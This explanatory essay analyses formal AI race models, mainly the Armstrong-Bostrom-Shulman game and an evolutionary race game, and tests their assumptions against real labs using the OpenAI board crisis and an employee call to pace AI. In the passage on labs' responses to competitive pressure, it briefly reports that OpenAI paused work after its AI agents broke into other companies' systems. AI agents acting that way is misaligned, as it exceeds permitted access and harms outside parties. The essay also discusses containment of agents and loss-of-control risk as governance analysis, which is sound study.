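# How Well Formal AI Race Models Describe Real AI Labs

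## What does the standard AI race model say, and when would it be true of real labs?

An AI race model is a small mathematical game in which several developers compete to build powerful AI and can move faster by taking less care. The players represent labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI systems, or the states behind them. Each player picks the action that serves it best, given what it expects the others to do. The modeller then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice, and works out how dangerous the race is there. Researchers used such games to study arms races and nuclear deterrence long before anyone applied them to AI.

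Most later work starts from what is now the standard model, a game that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman set out in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a short technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute that a journal published in 2016. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, call the model foundational and build on it a game about whether the United States and China could both halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all economically relevant work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the model while arguing that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were lagging behind a rival. Both papers apply a lesson from the game to real governments, and how safe that is depends on the rules of the game.

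### The rules

In the game, each of n teams has a capability c, which is how fast it could build AI if it took no precautions. Each team's c is random and independent of the others, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If the winner's safety level is s, its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

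A team that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster gives every team 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) write these as expected payoffs. The winner's is s, its probability of avoiding disaster, and each loser's is (1 − e) times the winner's s. They also point out that the disaster could be something short of extinction, such as an accident that leads to a complete ban on the technology, as long as it leaves every firm with nothing.

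Full safety lowers any team's score by exactly one point, so μ measures skill relative to that loss. At μ = 0.5, even the most skilled team loses if it is fully safe and a rival with no skill takes no precautions. At μ = 5, differences in skill usually outweigh anything a team can gain by cutting corners.

Enmity, e, is how much worse losing is than winning, divided by how much worse disaster is than winning. At e = 0.4 a rival's safe victory is 40% as bad as a disaster, and at e = 1 it is just as bad. A team can therefore have a low e because it likes its rivals or because it dreads disaster, and both cases are identical in the model.

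### Three versions of the race

Armstrong and colleagues solve the game three times, changing only what the teams know about capability.

In the no-information version no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. That sounds odd, but they thought it close to the state of AI research in 2013, when groups knew what money and talent they had but not how hard AI would be. Suppose every team chooses the same s, so that each wins with probability 1/n. Now one team trims its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, however many rivals it has. Winning in place of a rival is worth se to it, because it gets s where it would have got (1 − e)s. So the gain is εse/μ. The loss comes in the races it would have won anyway, a share 1/n of the total, where its AI is now ε less likely to work. That costs ε/n. At equilibrium the two balance:

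s = μ/(en)

When μ is at least en, the formula gives a value of 1 or more, so the teams choose total safety. Otherwise, the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en).

In the private-information version each team knows its own capability x and nothing about the others'. The same balancing of gain and loss gives s(x) = x/K, where K = en − e + 1, with total safety for any team whose x reaches K. Strong teams can afford care and weak ones cannot. The most capable team always wins, so the danger lies in races where even the best team is weak. Averaging 1 − s(x) over the capability of the winner gives a risk of

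- Kⁿ / ((n + 1)μⁿ) when μ is at least K
- 1 − nμ / ((n + 1)K) when μ is smaller than K

The 2013 report gives the wrong expression for smaller μ, 1 − μⁿ / ((n + 1)K). For five teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, it gives a probability of −7%, while direct integration gives 67%. It also doesn't match the other branch at the boundary, μ = K. With two teams and e = 0.5, it gives 50% there, while the other branch gives 33%. The corrected expression and the other branch both give 1/(n + 1) at the boundary.

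In the public-information version everyone sees everyone's capability, and only the gap Δ between the best two teams matters. Say the leader chooses s. The runner-up can overtake only by dropping below s − Δ, so it can expect at most s − Δ from winning. By losing it expects (1 − e)s. Overtaking stops being worthwhile once s is no higher than Δ/e, and the leader settles exactly there: as careful as it can be without tempting the runner-up. If e = 1 and the gap is 0.4, the leader picks s = 0.4 and the race ends in disaster six times in ten. If the gap is 1 or more it takes no risk at all. Averaged over all possible gaps, the risk is

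1 − μ / (e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹ / (e(n + 1)μⁿ)

when μ is at least e. When μ is smaller the last term drops out.

With μ = 2 the three versions give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

### The headline claims

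Halving enmity lowers the risk in every row of the table where the risk is above zero. Raising μ also lowers the risk, because cutting corners then gives less of an advantage. At μ = 0, where skill doesn't matter, the only equilibrium is to take no precautions.

Adding teams usually increases the danger, and Armstrong and colleagues find that it always does in the no-information and public-information versions. With private information, adding teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams take risks and the best team is less likely to be weak when there are more of them. At e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. They say this happens only at high μ, and that extra teams certainly make things worse at low μ. But under the corrected formula, going from two teams to three also lowers the risk slightly at low μ when e is below 1/7.

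The model is best known for its claim that teams are always safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. This makes it an example of what Bostrom calls an information hazard. Whether private information (knowing only one's own capability) or public information (knowing everyone's) is more dangerous depends on the case. Public information is never the safer of the two in the table, but it is safer for two teams with e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, where the risk is 50% with no information, 78% with private information and 67% with public information. As μ grows, the private-information risk shrinks in proportion to 1/μⁿ, and the public-information risk only in proportion to 1/μ.

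From these results, Armstrong and colleagues conclude that funders should favour technical approaches in which skipping precautions gives little advantage, and that teams should build trust, share discoveries and merge. Depending on enmity and μ, teams may do better to publish what they know or to keep it secret.

Bova and colleagues use the model to evaluate a Windfall Clause, under which developers promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. The pledge narrows the gap between winning and losing, so it acts like a cut in enmity. If two teams with e = 1, μ = 2 and public information each pledge half the prize to causes they regard as 40% as bad as a disaster, the formula gives an effective enmity of 0.625, and the risk falls from 42% to 28%. An estimate like that would be useful to a regulator, but the calculation establishes it only for the game.

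### Five simplifications

Five of the rules look plainly unlike a lab. Each one sits in a particular place in the mathematics.

1. Each team is a single decision-maker. It has one c, one s and one payoff, and it maximises that payoff. The equations have no room for a safety department that disagrees with the chief executive, or for investors who want something else.
2. Safety is one number that trades off against speed. The same s appears as a subtraction in the score c − s and again as the probability that the AI works. Every unit of care therefore slows a team down and protects the world at a fixed rate, which is the same for all teams.
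3. There is a finish line. The highest score takes the prize, and the payoffs 1 and 1 − e arrive once, at the end. Nobody earns anything along the way or catches up afterwards.
4. Only the winner can cause a disaster. The risk is 1 minus the winner's s, and the losers' safety levels have no effect on it. Armstrong and colleagues state this openly in a footnote. In the public-information version with e = 1, a runner-up close enough to tempt the leader into risk takes no precautions at all, and its recklessness adds nothing to the danger.
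5. The game happens once. Each team picks s a single time, and no team sees a rival's choice and answers it. The equations contain no time.

The last rule fits poorly with how Armstrong and colleagues justify their use of Nash equilibrium. They picture each team reducing its safety a little, then a little more, as the others do the same. In that account, teams watch and respond to each other over time, which the game doesn't allow.

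Later modellers have usually dropped these rules one at a time. Thirteen years after the original model, Roussel and colleagues say their own game is limited because it is played only once, treats each nation as a single rational actor, and ends when someone wins, so that only the winner's safety counts.

### The evolutionary race game

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) began a second family of models. In its main runs, a population of 100 players races in pairs. Players who earn little tend to copy those who earn more, and no player calculates an equilibrium.

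A race takes W development steps. At each step a player is either safe, which has a cost and moves it at speed 1, or unsafe, which costs nothing and moves it at a higher speed v. (Han and colleagues write s for this speed, but v avoids confusion with the safety level.) Each step brings a modest benefit from selling intermediate products, which the two players split in proportion to their speeds, and the first to complete step W wins a much larger prize B. A player that is always unsafe loses everything it has earned with probability p, and one that is unsafe half the time does so with probability p/2. Others may also discover unsafe conduct at any step, in which case the player earns nothing for that step. Some players are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some start safe and then copy their rival's last move.

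When W is small, the prize B outweighs the other payoffs. Two safe players split B. Two unsafe players also split it, but they finish v times sooner and keep their winnings with probability 1 − p. Per step, the players as a group therefore do better being safe if p > 1 − 1/v. Unsafe behaviour can still spread above that threshold, because an unsafe player who meets a safe one takes the whole prize. Measured in half-prizes, a safe player earns 1 against another safe player and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe player earns v(1 − p) against another unsafe one and twice that against a safe one. Safety spreads only if 1 is greater than 3v(1 − p), or p > 1 − 1/(3v).

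At v = 1.5, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, players choose to be safe without regulation. Between the thresholds, everyone would be better off if all were safe, but the population turns unsafe anyway, so Han and colleagues want rules there. Below 33%, cutting corners benefits the players both individually and as a group, and Han and colleagues warn that safety rules would do harm. That warning deserves some caution because the game's measure of welfare is the racers' average payoff, which leaves out the public.

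When W is very large, the steady income from each step matters more than the distant prize, so safe behaviour wins out for most settings. The conflict reverses where the risk is small, because the players would earn more by taking it but still play safe.

This game shares three of the five simplifications. Each player is one decision-maker, safety is a switch with a fixed speed bonus for turning it off, and there is a finish line at step W. Unlike the standard model, it runs over time, and copycat players can respond to a rival's conduct. In the basic version a disaster ruins only the player who cut corners, while in the standard model it ruins everybody. Han and colleagues report that their early-race thresholds still hold when the racers share the damage. A follow-up paper, *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020), makes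 the chance of disaster depend on how many safety steps the winning team or teams skipped, so that version shares the fourth simplification too.

### What it would take to carry a result over to labs

Whether a race model's results apply to real labs is a question of what social scientists call external validity. The review article *External Validity* defines the term as how far inferences from one study's sample apply to a broader or different population. In a race model, the sample is a set of imaginary teams and the population is a few real companies. Reiss (2019), in *Against external validity*, argues that this framing encourages poor reasoning about evidence and that researchers should reason directly about the system they care about. That is good advice for race models. It means asking what is known about labs before asking how far the model applies to them.

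Armstrong and colleagues knew the game was unrealistic, so pointing this out settles very little. In a footnote they list possible refinements, such as fuzzy information, unequal enmities and a dynamic process, and conclude that "the simple model is enough to gain useful insights". The abstract of the journal version, *Racing to the precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), is more guarded, and makes the practical lessons depend on whether the results "persist in more realistic models". Bova and colleagues are more hopeful, and suggest that because the model is so simple, a wide family of similar models probably shares its main conclusions. They may be right, but checking this would require building those models.

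The best general defence of simple models comes from the economist Robert Sugden, whose *Credible Worlds* (2000) examines two famous examples. In George Akerlof's imaginary used-car market, trade collapses because sellers know more than buyers. In Thomas Schelling's checkerboard city, dimes and pennies represent residents who want only a third of their neighbours to be like them, yet the city ends up sharply segregated. Sugden argues that such models are parallel worlds rather than simplified copies of the real one, so applying their results to the real world always takes an inductive leap. The leap is safer if the result survives changes to the set-up, as he expects Schelling's would if the squares became hexagons. It is also safer if the imagined world is credible in the way a realistic novel is, with people who could exist and who act in character. Sugden's *Credible worlds, capacities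 and mechanisms* (2009) defends this account against two rivals, one of which treats modelling as exploring concepts on the way to a real explanation. On that rival view, the standard race model would be a tool for thinking about races but would not by itself explain anything about labs.

In *Economics Rules* (2015), the Harvard economist Dani Rodrik calls an assumption critical if making it more realistic would substantially change the model's conclusion. Grüne-Yanoff and Marchionni (2018), in *Modeling model selection in model pluralism*, restate the idea formally and retell his example of a cigarette tax. The textbook model of a competitive market assumes very many firms, which is false of the tobacco industry. The model predicts that the tax will raise the price of cigarettes, and this is also true with few firms, so the assumption is not critical for that question. The same assumption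 could make the model's answer to another question wrong. Rodrik's *Second thoughts on economics rules* (2018), which sums up the book as "a model, not the model", accepts that whether an assumption is critical depends on the question being asked.

These arguments yield three tests for any simplification in a race model: whether it is false of labs, whether replacing it with something truer changes the direction of the prediction or only its size, and whether data on labs could show which version is right. The worst simplifications are false, reverse a prediction, and can't be checked. If correcting a false simplification only moves a prediction from 42% to 35%, the simplification hardly matters, because nobody should have trusted the exact figure anyway.

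The test about direction is hard to apply because intuition is a poor guide to which assumptions are critical. Roussel and colleagues say they go beyond the standard model by letting the harm from a loss of control exceed the benefit of a win. They give a safe win the value 1, a safe loss 1 − W and a catastrophe −C, and allow C to exceed 1. But only the relative spacing of payoffs matters to a player who maximises expected payoff. Shifting and rescaling theirs so that a catastrophe is 0 and a win is 1 gives the standard model's payoffs, with enmity e = W/(1 + C). Making the catastrophe worse therefore has the same effect as lowering enmity, which the standard model already allowed.

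The seemingly minor restriction to two choices does change the results of their game. States can either race, with a 15% chance of catastrophe, or pause, with none. For two equally capable states that are fairly sure superintelligence is possible, and with e between roughly 0.1 and 0.39, there are two stable outcomes, one where both pause and one where both race. Which one occurs depends on what each state expects the other to do, so diplomacy can change the outcome.

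A second simplification, that every capability between 0 and μ is equally likely, looks harmless but bears directly on a headline claim. If capability instead follows an exponential distribution with mean m, most teams bunch near the bottom, a few are far ahead, and there is no ceiling. In the no-information version, a small cut ε in safety then raises the chance of winning by ε/(nm). The n cancels out, so s = m/e for any number of teams. With public information, the average gap between the best two teams is m for any number of teams, and the risk is 1 − (m/e)(1 − exp(−e/m)).

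With m = 1, which matches the average capability when μ = 2, and e = 1, the public-information risk is 37% whether there are two teams, five, or fifty. Under the original rule, it rises from 42% with two teams to 67% with five. Extra teams cluster near the top when capability has a ceiling, which shrinks the leader's margin, but they don't shrink it when there is no ceiling. Whether more labs make a race more dangerous therefore depends on the shape of the capability distribution. Enmity still raises the risk under either rule, and ignorance is still safest.

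Grüne-Yanoff and Marchionni describe four ways that Rodrik allows a model to be checked against data: whether its critical assumptions roughly fit the case, whether its mechanism really operates there, whether its main result matches what happens, and whether its side implications do. For AI races, the main result can't be checked, because it is the probability of a disaster that has never happened and there is no record of past cases to compare with the 42%. The other three can be checked with evidence about labs, such as how far apart the leading ones are and whether they test less when a rival catches up.

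## Is a lab a single decision-maker?

Social scientists call a company or government a unitary actor when they treat it as one decision-maker with one set of goals. The standard model gives each lab one enmity value, one view of how likely its AI is to cause a disaster and one safety level, although people inside real labs disagree about all three.

The disagreement can greatly change the risk the model predicts. Suppose two labs have μ = 1 and no information about capability, so that s = μ/(en) = 1/(2e). If the people in charge of both labs have e = 0.5, they choose s = 1 and there is no risk of disaster. If they have e = 1, they choose s = 0.5 and the risk is 50%. If each lab employs people of both kinds, the risk can therefore be 0 or 50% depending on who is in charge, even though the companies, the technology and the prize are the same.

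A change of power in just one lab can make both labs less safe. If only one lab gets leaders with e = 1, solving the game with unequal enmities gives that lab a safety level of 0.68. The other lab's safety level falls from 1 to 0.78, although its leaders' preferences haven't changed. The risk of disaster is 28%.

Leaders' views about risk matter as much as their enmity. If leaders believe the chance of disaster is k(1 − s) when it is really 1 − s, balancing gains and losses as before gives s = μ/(en) + 1 − 1/k. Leaders with e = 0.5 who underestimate the chance of disaster by a third (k = 2/3) choose s = 0.5, the same as leaders with e = 1 who judge the risk correctly. Leaders who are both hostile (e = 1) and optimistic (k = 2/3) take no precautions.

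Disagreement within a lab does not by itself invalidate the model, however. If the people in a lab agreed to maximise a fixed weighted average of their payoffs, the lab would behave exactly like a single decision-maker whose enmity is the weighted average of theirs. An even split between e = 0.5 and e = 1 gives e = 0.75, s = 0.67 and a risk of 33%. The single-decision-maker assumption fails when the weights shift, or when one group can block a decision or leave.

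### Who decides

Many groups have some say over how careful a lab is, and they want different things.

- Founders and chief executives choose what to train and when to release it. They gain the most standing from winning, and a board can dismiss them.
- Directors often have less to gain. At OpenAI in 2023 the outside directors held no equity, so a faster launch earned them nothing.
- Investors lose money if their lab falls behind. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, cite an estimate by the news site The Information that Anthropic made computing deals worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Much of that commits the company for years.
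- Safety staff can object or resign. A disaster would hurt them as much as anyone, and a delay costs them little unless they hold shares.
- Product teams need new models to sell.
- Cloud partners rent computers to labs and sometimes own part of them. A partner that serves several labs gets paid whichever one wins, so its enmity may be close to zero.
- Governments can block a release. In the summer of 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, as Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported.

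Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop now belong to different parties, with no structure connecting them. Independent evaluators, for example, can inspect and warn but can't stop anything. The standard model represents all three with one number, s, controlled by one player.

### OpenAI's board crisis

On 17 November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that governed OpenAI removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (OpenAI, 2023). The remaining directors were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

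Altman learned of the decision that day on a call Sutskever had scheduled the evening before. Soon afterwards the board briefed Microsoft, which owned 49% of OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary, but told no other investors, and OpenAI's managers found out from the public announcement. This account comes from *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a news report by the education company DeepLearning.AI. By the end of the day OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had resigned along with three senior researchers. One was the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023). The firing set off what Good Morning America's *Sam Altman to remain as CEO of OpenAI, rejoin board* (2024) calls an employee revolt. Four days after the announcement, OpenAI decided to rehire Altman.

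OpenAI's board fired Altman because it had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about safety or the pace of development, according to the law firm WilmerHale, which the company's new board hired to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024. Toner's account makes the separation between trust and safety less clear. Two months after the summary came out, Fortune (2024) reported her claim that Altman was enraged by a paper she had co-written, which rated Anthropic's approach to safety above OpenAI's, and that he lied to other directors to get her off the board. Her account shouldn't be dismissed, because OpenAI commissioned the review itself and published only a summary.

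For race models, the directors' motive for firing Altman matters less than the effect on the company. They had the legal authority to fire him, and WilmerHale found that they used it within their discretion, but they didn't foresee that doing so would destabilise the company. In the standard model a team owns its capability c, but much of a real lab's capability consists of people who can resign. Researchers can therefore veto a decision by threatening to leave, even though no company charter gives them that power.

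Safety staff had much less power. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 and posted that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He had helped lead the superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI smarter than people, and OpenAI dissolved the team around the same time. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that none of this triggered any accountability mechanism and that no outside body had the power to step in.

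Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, both went to Anthropic, though Schulman left within six months for Thinking Machines Lab. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes Anthropic as very good at attracting safety-minded researchers but less good at keeping them as its business grows. Moves like these sort more and less careful people into different labs. By the arithmetic above, this sorting slightly lowers the risk of disaster, even though one lab loses its most careful staff, because a careful lab gives its rival less reason to rush. If each group's influence is proportional to its size, the risk is 33% with two evenly mixed labs at e = 0.75, and 28% with one lab at e = 0.5 and the other at e = 1.

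OpenAI has since changed its board and its profit structure. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024 along with three new directors. In May 2025 he told employees that the company would replace its capped-profit arrangement, which limited what investors could earn, with "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". OpenAI completed the restructuring that October. The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits* describes a court brief in which former employees urged the judge to take the original nonprofit limits seriously. In the standard model, a cap on profits works like the Windfall Clause, so removing it raises every stockholder's enmity.

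### Do investors and competition force a lab to act as one?

An economist might reply that disagreements inside a company don't matter much, because a lab that gives up speed loses customers, staff and funding, and investors then replace whoever was responsible. Competition would make the lab behave as if it had a single goal, whatever its people believe.

OpenAI's history partly supports this reply. The directors without equity lost to people with more at stake in the company, and its legal structure later became more like an ordinary company's. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, predicts that OpenAI and Anthropic will keep drifting towards maximising profit. It argues that limits on shareholders won't prevent this, because other groups with large claims on future profits push the same way.

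But even if investors get their way, it isn't obvious that they should want a reckless lab. Economists study this with principal-agent models, in which an owner (the principal) hires a manager (the agent) whose goals may differ from the owner's. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) analyses competing owners who use their managers' contracts to change what rival firms do. When firms compete by choosing how much to produce, each owner rewards its manager for producing more than profit alone would justify. When firms compete on price, owners make their managers less aggressive.

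The standard model resembles price competition, because a lab's best safety level rises when its rival becomes safer. With μ = 1 again, two owners with e = 1 who run their own labs each choose s = 0.5 and have an expected payoff of 0.25. If one owner publicly hands its lab to a manager with e = 0.5, safety becomes 0.78 at that lab and 0.68 at its rival. The delegating owner's expected payoff rises to 0.31, even though its lab wins only 40% of the time. If both owners delegate this way, both labs choose total safety and each owner's expected payoff is 0.5. Neither can then gain by switching to a more hostile manager. Selfish investors could therefore want someone in charge who cares more about safety than they do.

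This works only if the rival believes the owner can't overrule the manager. If the owner can quietly do so, the rival expects s = 0.5 and the appointment achieves nothing. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) shows how unreliable such commitments are at real labs. OpenAI and Anthropic both raised billions from profit-seeking investors while letting self-appointed guardians decide how much profit to give up for the company's mission. The paper also describes a "kill switch" at Anthropic that lets a super-majority of investors remove its guardians. Fortune (2026) counted only three companies that had ever set up guardians of this kind. One ended in failure, one had already broken down once, and the third, Anthropic, had just filed confidentially to go public.

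A commitment written into law would be harder to undo. Fan and Nguyen propose requiring AI start-ups to have a board-level safety committee. Even then, formal power may not be enough. Rosenbacke and colleagues say that a stop authority nobody has used or tested "is a claim, not a fact". OpenAI's board did use its authority in 2023, but its decision was reversed.

The reply about competition therefore explains reasonably well where OpenAI ended up after two years, but it poorly explains how the lab behaved during that time. It also assumes that investors would choose speed, which the standard model treats as a mistake if they can commit to something else.

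### Employees who asked for a brake

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of rival labs published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. By 2 August, 1,324 people had signed, according to the software developer Simon Willison.

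Executives also signed, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI chief research officer Mark Chen, and Google DeepMind chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. Sutskever, who sat on the board that fired Altman and now runs a rival company, signed as well, as did Pachocki, who resigned the day Altman was fired and is now OpenAI's chief scientist.

Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that nobody was asking for an immediate stop. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that many signers he had talked to wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself.

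Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the statement, and that Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped shape its wording. At those two labs, then, the statement was not a revolt of employees against employers. A lab that acted as a single decision-maker might have endorsed it too. In the standard model with two labs, e = 1 and μ = 1, each lab expects 0.25 at equilibrium but would expect 0.5 if something forced both to be fully safe, so the model's players should also ask for outside enforcement if the rules let them.

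Meta is a better example of a divided lab. On the day the statement came out, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a manifesto presenting widely available "personal superintelligence" as protection against a future controlled by a few companies and governments, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and its director of alignment and risk, Summer Yue, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Someone could consistently hold both positions, but Zuckerberg was worried about too few people having the technology, while Zhao and Yue were worried about it arriving too fast. A single enmity value and a single view of risk can't represent both concerns.

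The statement also suggests that enmity differs between a lab's staff and its owners. Schulman, who signed as chief scientist of Thinking Machines, had worked for two of its competitors. A researcher who has worked for a rival and might do so again probably loses much less from that rival's success than a shareholder does.

People in the same lab can agree about the risk and still act differently. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic and accused both labs of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Hubinger stayed, saying Anthropic was trying its best, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

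The statement partly supports the reply that competition overrides internal disagreement in determining what labs do. Its signers said competitive pressure kept their employers from slowing down alone, and signing didn't commit anyone to slow down. Competition didn't prevent every slowdown, since OpenAI paused parts of its model development that summer after its agents broke into other companies' systems. But a model that predicted labs' behavior from what their chief scientists said they wanted would have been inaccurate.

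### Games inside games

The political scientist Robert Putnam developed a way to study players that are internally divided. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiation as a two-level game, in which a leader bargains with both foreign counterparts and domestic groups and needs a deal that both will accept. Putnam calls the set of deals that the domestic groups would accept the win-set. Two sides can agree only where their win-sets overlap.

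Putnam's main example is the Bonn summit of 1978. West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy by 1% of national output, the United States agreed to free domestic oil prices by the end of 1980, and Japan agreed to make new efforts to reach 7% growth. Putnam argues that these governments probably wouldn't have made these commitments without the summit, and that no deal would have been possible unless a powerful minority inside each government had already wanted what the other governments were demanding. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, pretended to be reluctant and "let himself be pushed" into a policy he privately favoured.

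The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* may be trying something similar. They asked outsiders to press their own employers for something many of them already favour. A unitary player can want a deal that binds both it and its rivals, but it has no internal opposition for outside pressure to overcome. In a two-level game, that pressure can change the result, so a deal may be possible even when it would be impossible in a model of unitary labs.

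Internal division can also make deals fail. Putnam separates voluntary defection, in which a player breaks a promise because cheating benefits them, from involuntary defection, in which a leader means to keep a promise but can't get it accepted at home. Involuntary defection is more likely when the win-set, the range of deals that would be accepted at home, is small. A small win-set also strengthens a negotiator's bargaining position, so a chief executive who can truthfully say that investors would never accept a longer pause may get a better deal or no deal at all.

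We can roughly estimate how much this matters using the game by Roussel and colleagues, in which it can be stable for both players to pause or for both to race. Suppose two equal states have promised to pause, but each thinks the other's promise might collapse for domestic reasons. At e = 0.2, a state should keep its own promise as long as it puts the chance of the other's collapsing below about 70%. That limit falls to about a third at e = 0.3 and about 15% at e = 0.35. Two governments could therefore trust each other's intentions completely and still race because each doubts that the other can keep its promise. Labs face the same problem. For example, a rival would have been unwise to rely on a slowdown promised by OpenAI's 2023 board.

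Newer race models mostly still treat each player as a single decision-maker. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which studies when rival AI firms can sustain pacing, does this for firms, as Roussel and colleagues do for states.

### States as players

A model of a race between the United States and China combines each country's labs and government into one player. Roussel and colleagues justify using only two players by pointing out how concentrated computing infrastructure and talent are. In the United States, though, private companies control most of both, and their aims differ from the government's. In July 2026, Altman said OpenAI had talked with the White House about the need to pace AI. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause", arguing that China wouldn't. Yet his administration had spent part of the summer holding back American models.

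Politicians and officials disagree among themselves as well. Putnam says the state should be a plural noun, "the state, they". He cites a study by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who found that top decision-makers were divided in half of the international crises they examined. Taking this internal bargaining into account improved predictions.

Merging each country's labs into a single national player also may not reduce risk if it raises enmity. Armstrong and colleagues recommend that teams merge because fewer teams usually means less risk, but in the no-information version of their model, risk depends on the number of players multiplied by their enmity. When μ = 1, four labs with e = 0.5, two in each country, have a 50% risk of disaster. If each country's labs merge under a government, and the two governments are twice as hostile to each other as the labs were (e = 1), the risk is still 50%.

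## Can safety be one number that trades off against speed?

A lab's leaders must decide on several kinds of safety work, and not all of them slow the lab down. The standard model combines them into one number, s, and assumes that more safety always slows a team down. Newer models often keep this assumption. Roussel and colleagues, for example, call safety "a tax on capability".

### What s contains

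Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. As the standard race model assumes, it uses researchers and computing power that could otherwise go towards stronger AI models. But a system that does what its users want is also a better product. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on whether insurers could regulate AI labs, concludes that spending on safety is hard to separate from spending on product quality. Published alignment research also makes rivals' systems safer for free.

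Testing before release slows a lab down because each product waits for the tests to finish, and it improves the product only if the lab fixes what the tests find. The standard model leaves out a benefit of waiting, which is that a firm can learn from a rival's experiment instead of running its own. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competing firms may wait too long for this reason, or may deploy too early to gain a first-mover advantage.

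Security keeps others from copying a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Strict access rules slow a lab's own researchers, but they also protect its lead, which gives it time for other kinds of safety. In the public-information version of the standard model, the leader chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead. If e = 1 and a theft cuts the lead from 0.4 to 0.2, the risk of disaster rises from 60% to 80%.

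Containment means restricting what AI agents can reach and watching what they do. Labs now use AI to do AI research, so containment can slow that research. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) considers a rule under which a lab may do capability research only with models that are some months old. In Gan's scenario, a lag of 21 months delays progress by up to a year. Failing to contain agents can also cause delays, as OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026 showed. Customers also want agents that stay within their permissions.

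Limits on deployment, such as refusing dangerous requests or selling a model only to selected customers, mainly reduce a lab's revenue. Some business goes to rivals, but the lab's researchers can keep working on the next model.

Only testing and some forms of containment closely match the rule that every unit of care slows a lab down.

### The exchange rate

To see how much depends on this rule, replace the score c − s with c − ks. Here k is the exchange rate between safety and speed, meaning how many points of capability total safety costs. The standard model sets k = 1. In the no-information version, cutting safety now gains k times as much speed, so the equilibrium becomes

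s = μ/(ken)

When there are two teams and μ and e are both 1, the teams choose s = 0.5 if k = 1. If k = 0.5, they choose s = 1, and the risk of disaster falls from 50% to zero.

The other versions are less sensitive, but k matters a great deal in all of them. The risks for the same two teams are:

| Exchange rate k | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
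| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Dividing every team's score by k doesn't change who wins, so a race with exchange rate k and range μ is the same as a standard race with range μ/k. The standard model can therefore handle any constant, positive k. But its μ then depends on both how much labs differ in skill and how much safety slows them down, so choosing a value for μ requires knowing both. If k is zero or negative, teams lose nothing by being careful and have no reason to cut corners.

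The last few precautions probably slow a team more than the first few, which a constant k ignores. If a team instead loses ks² points at safety level s, total safety still takes away k points, but the equilibrium becomes s = √(μ/(2ken)). Our two teams again choose 0.5 when k = 1, but halving k now raises s only to 0.71, so the risk falls to 29% instead of zero.

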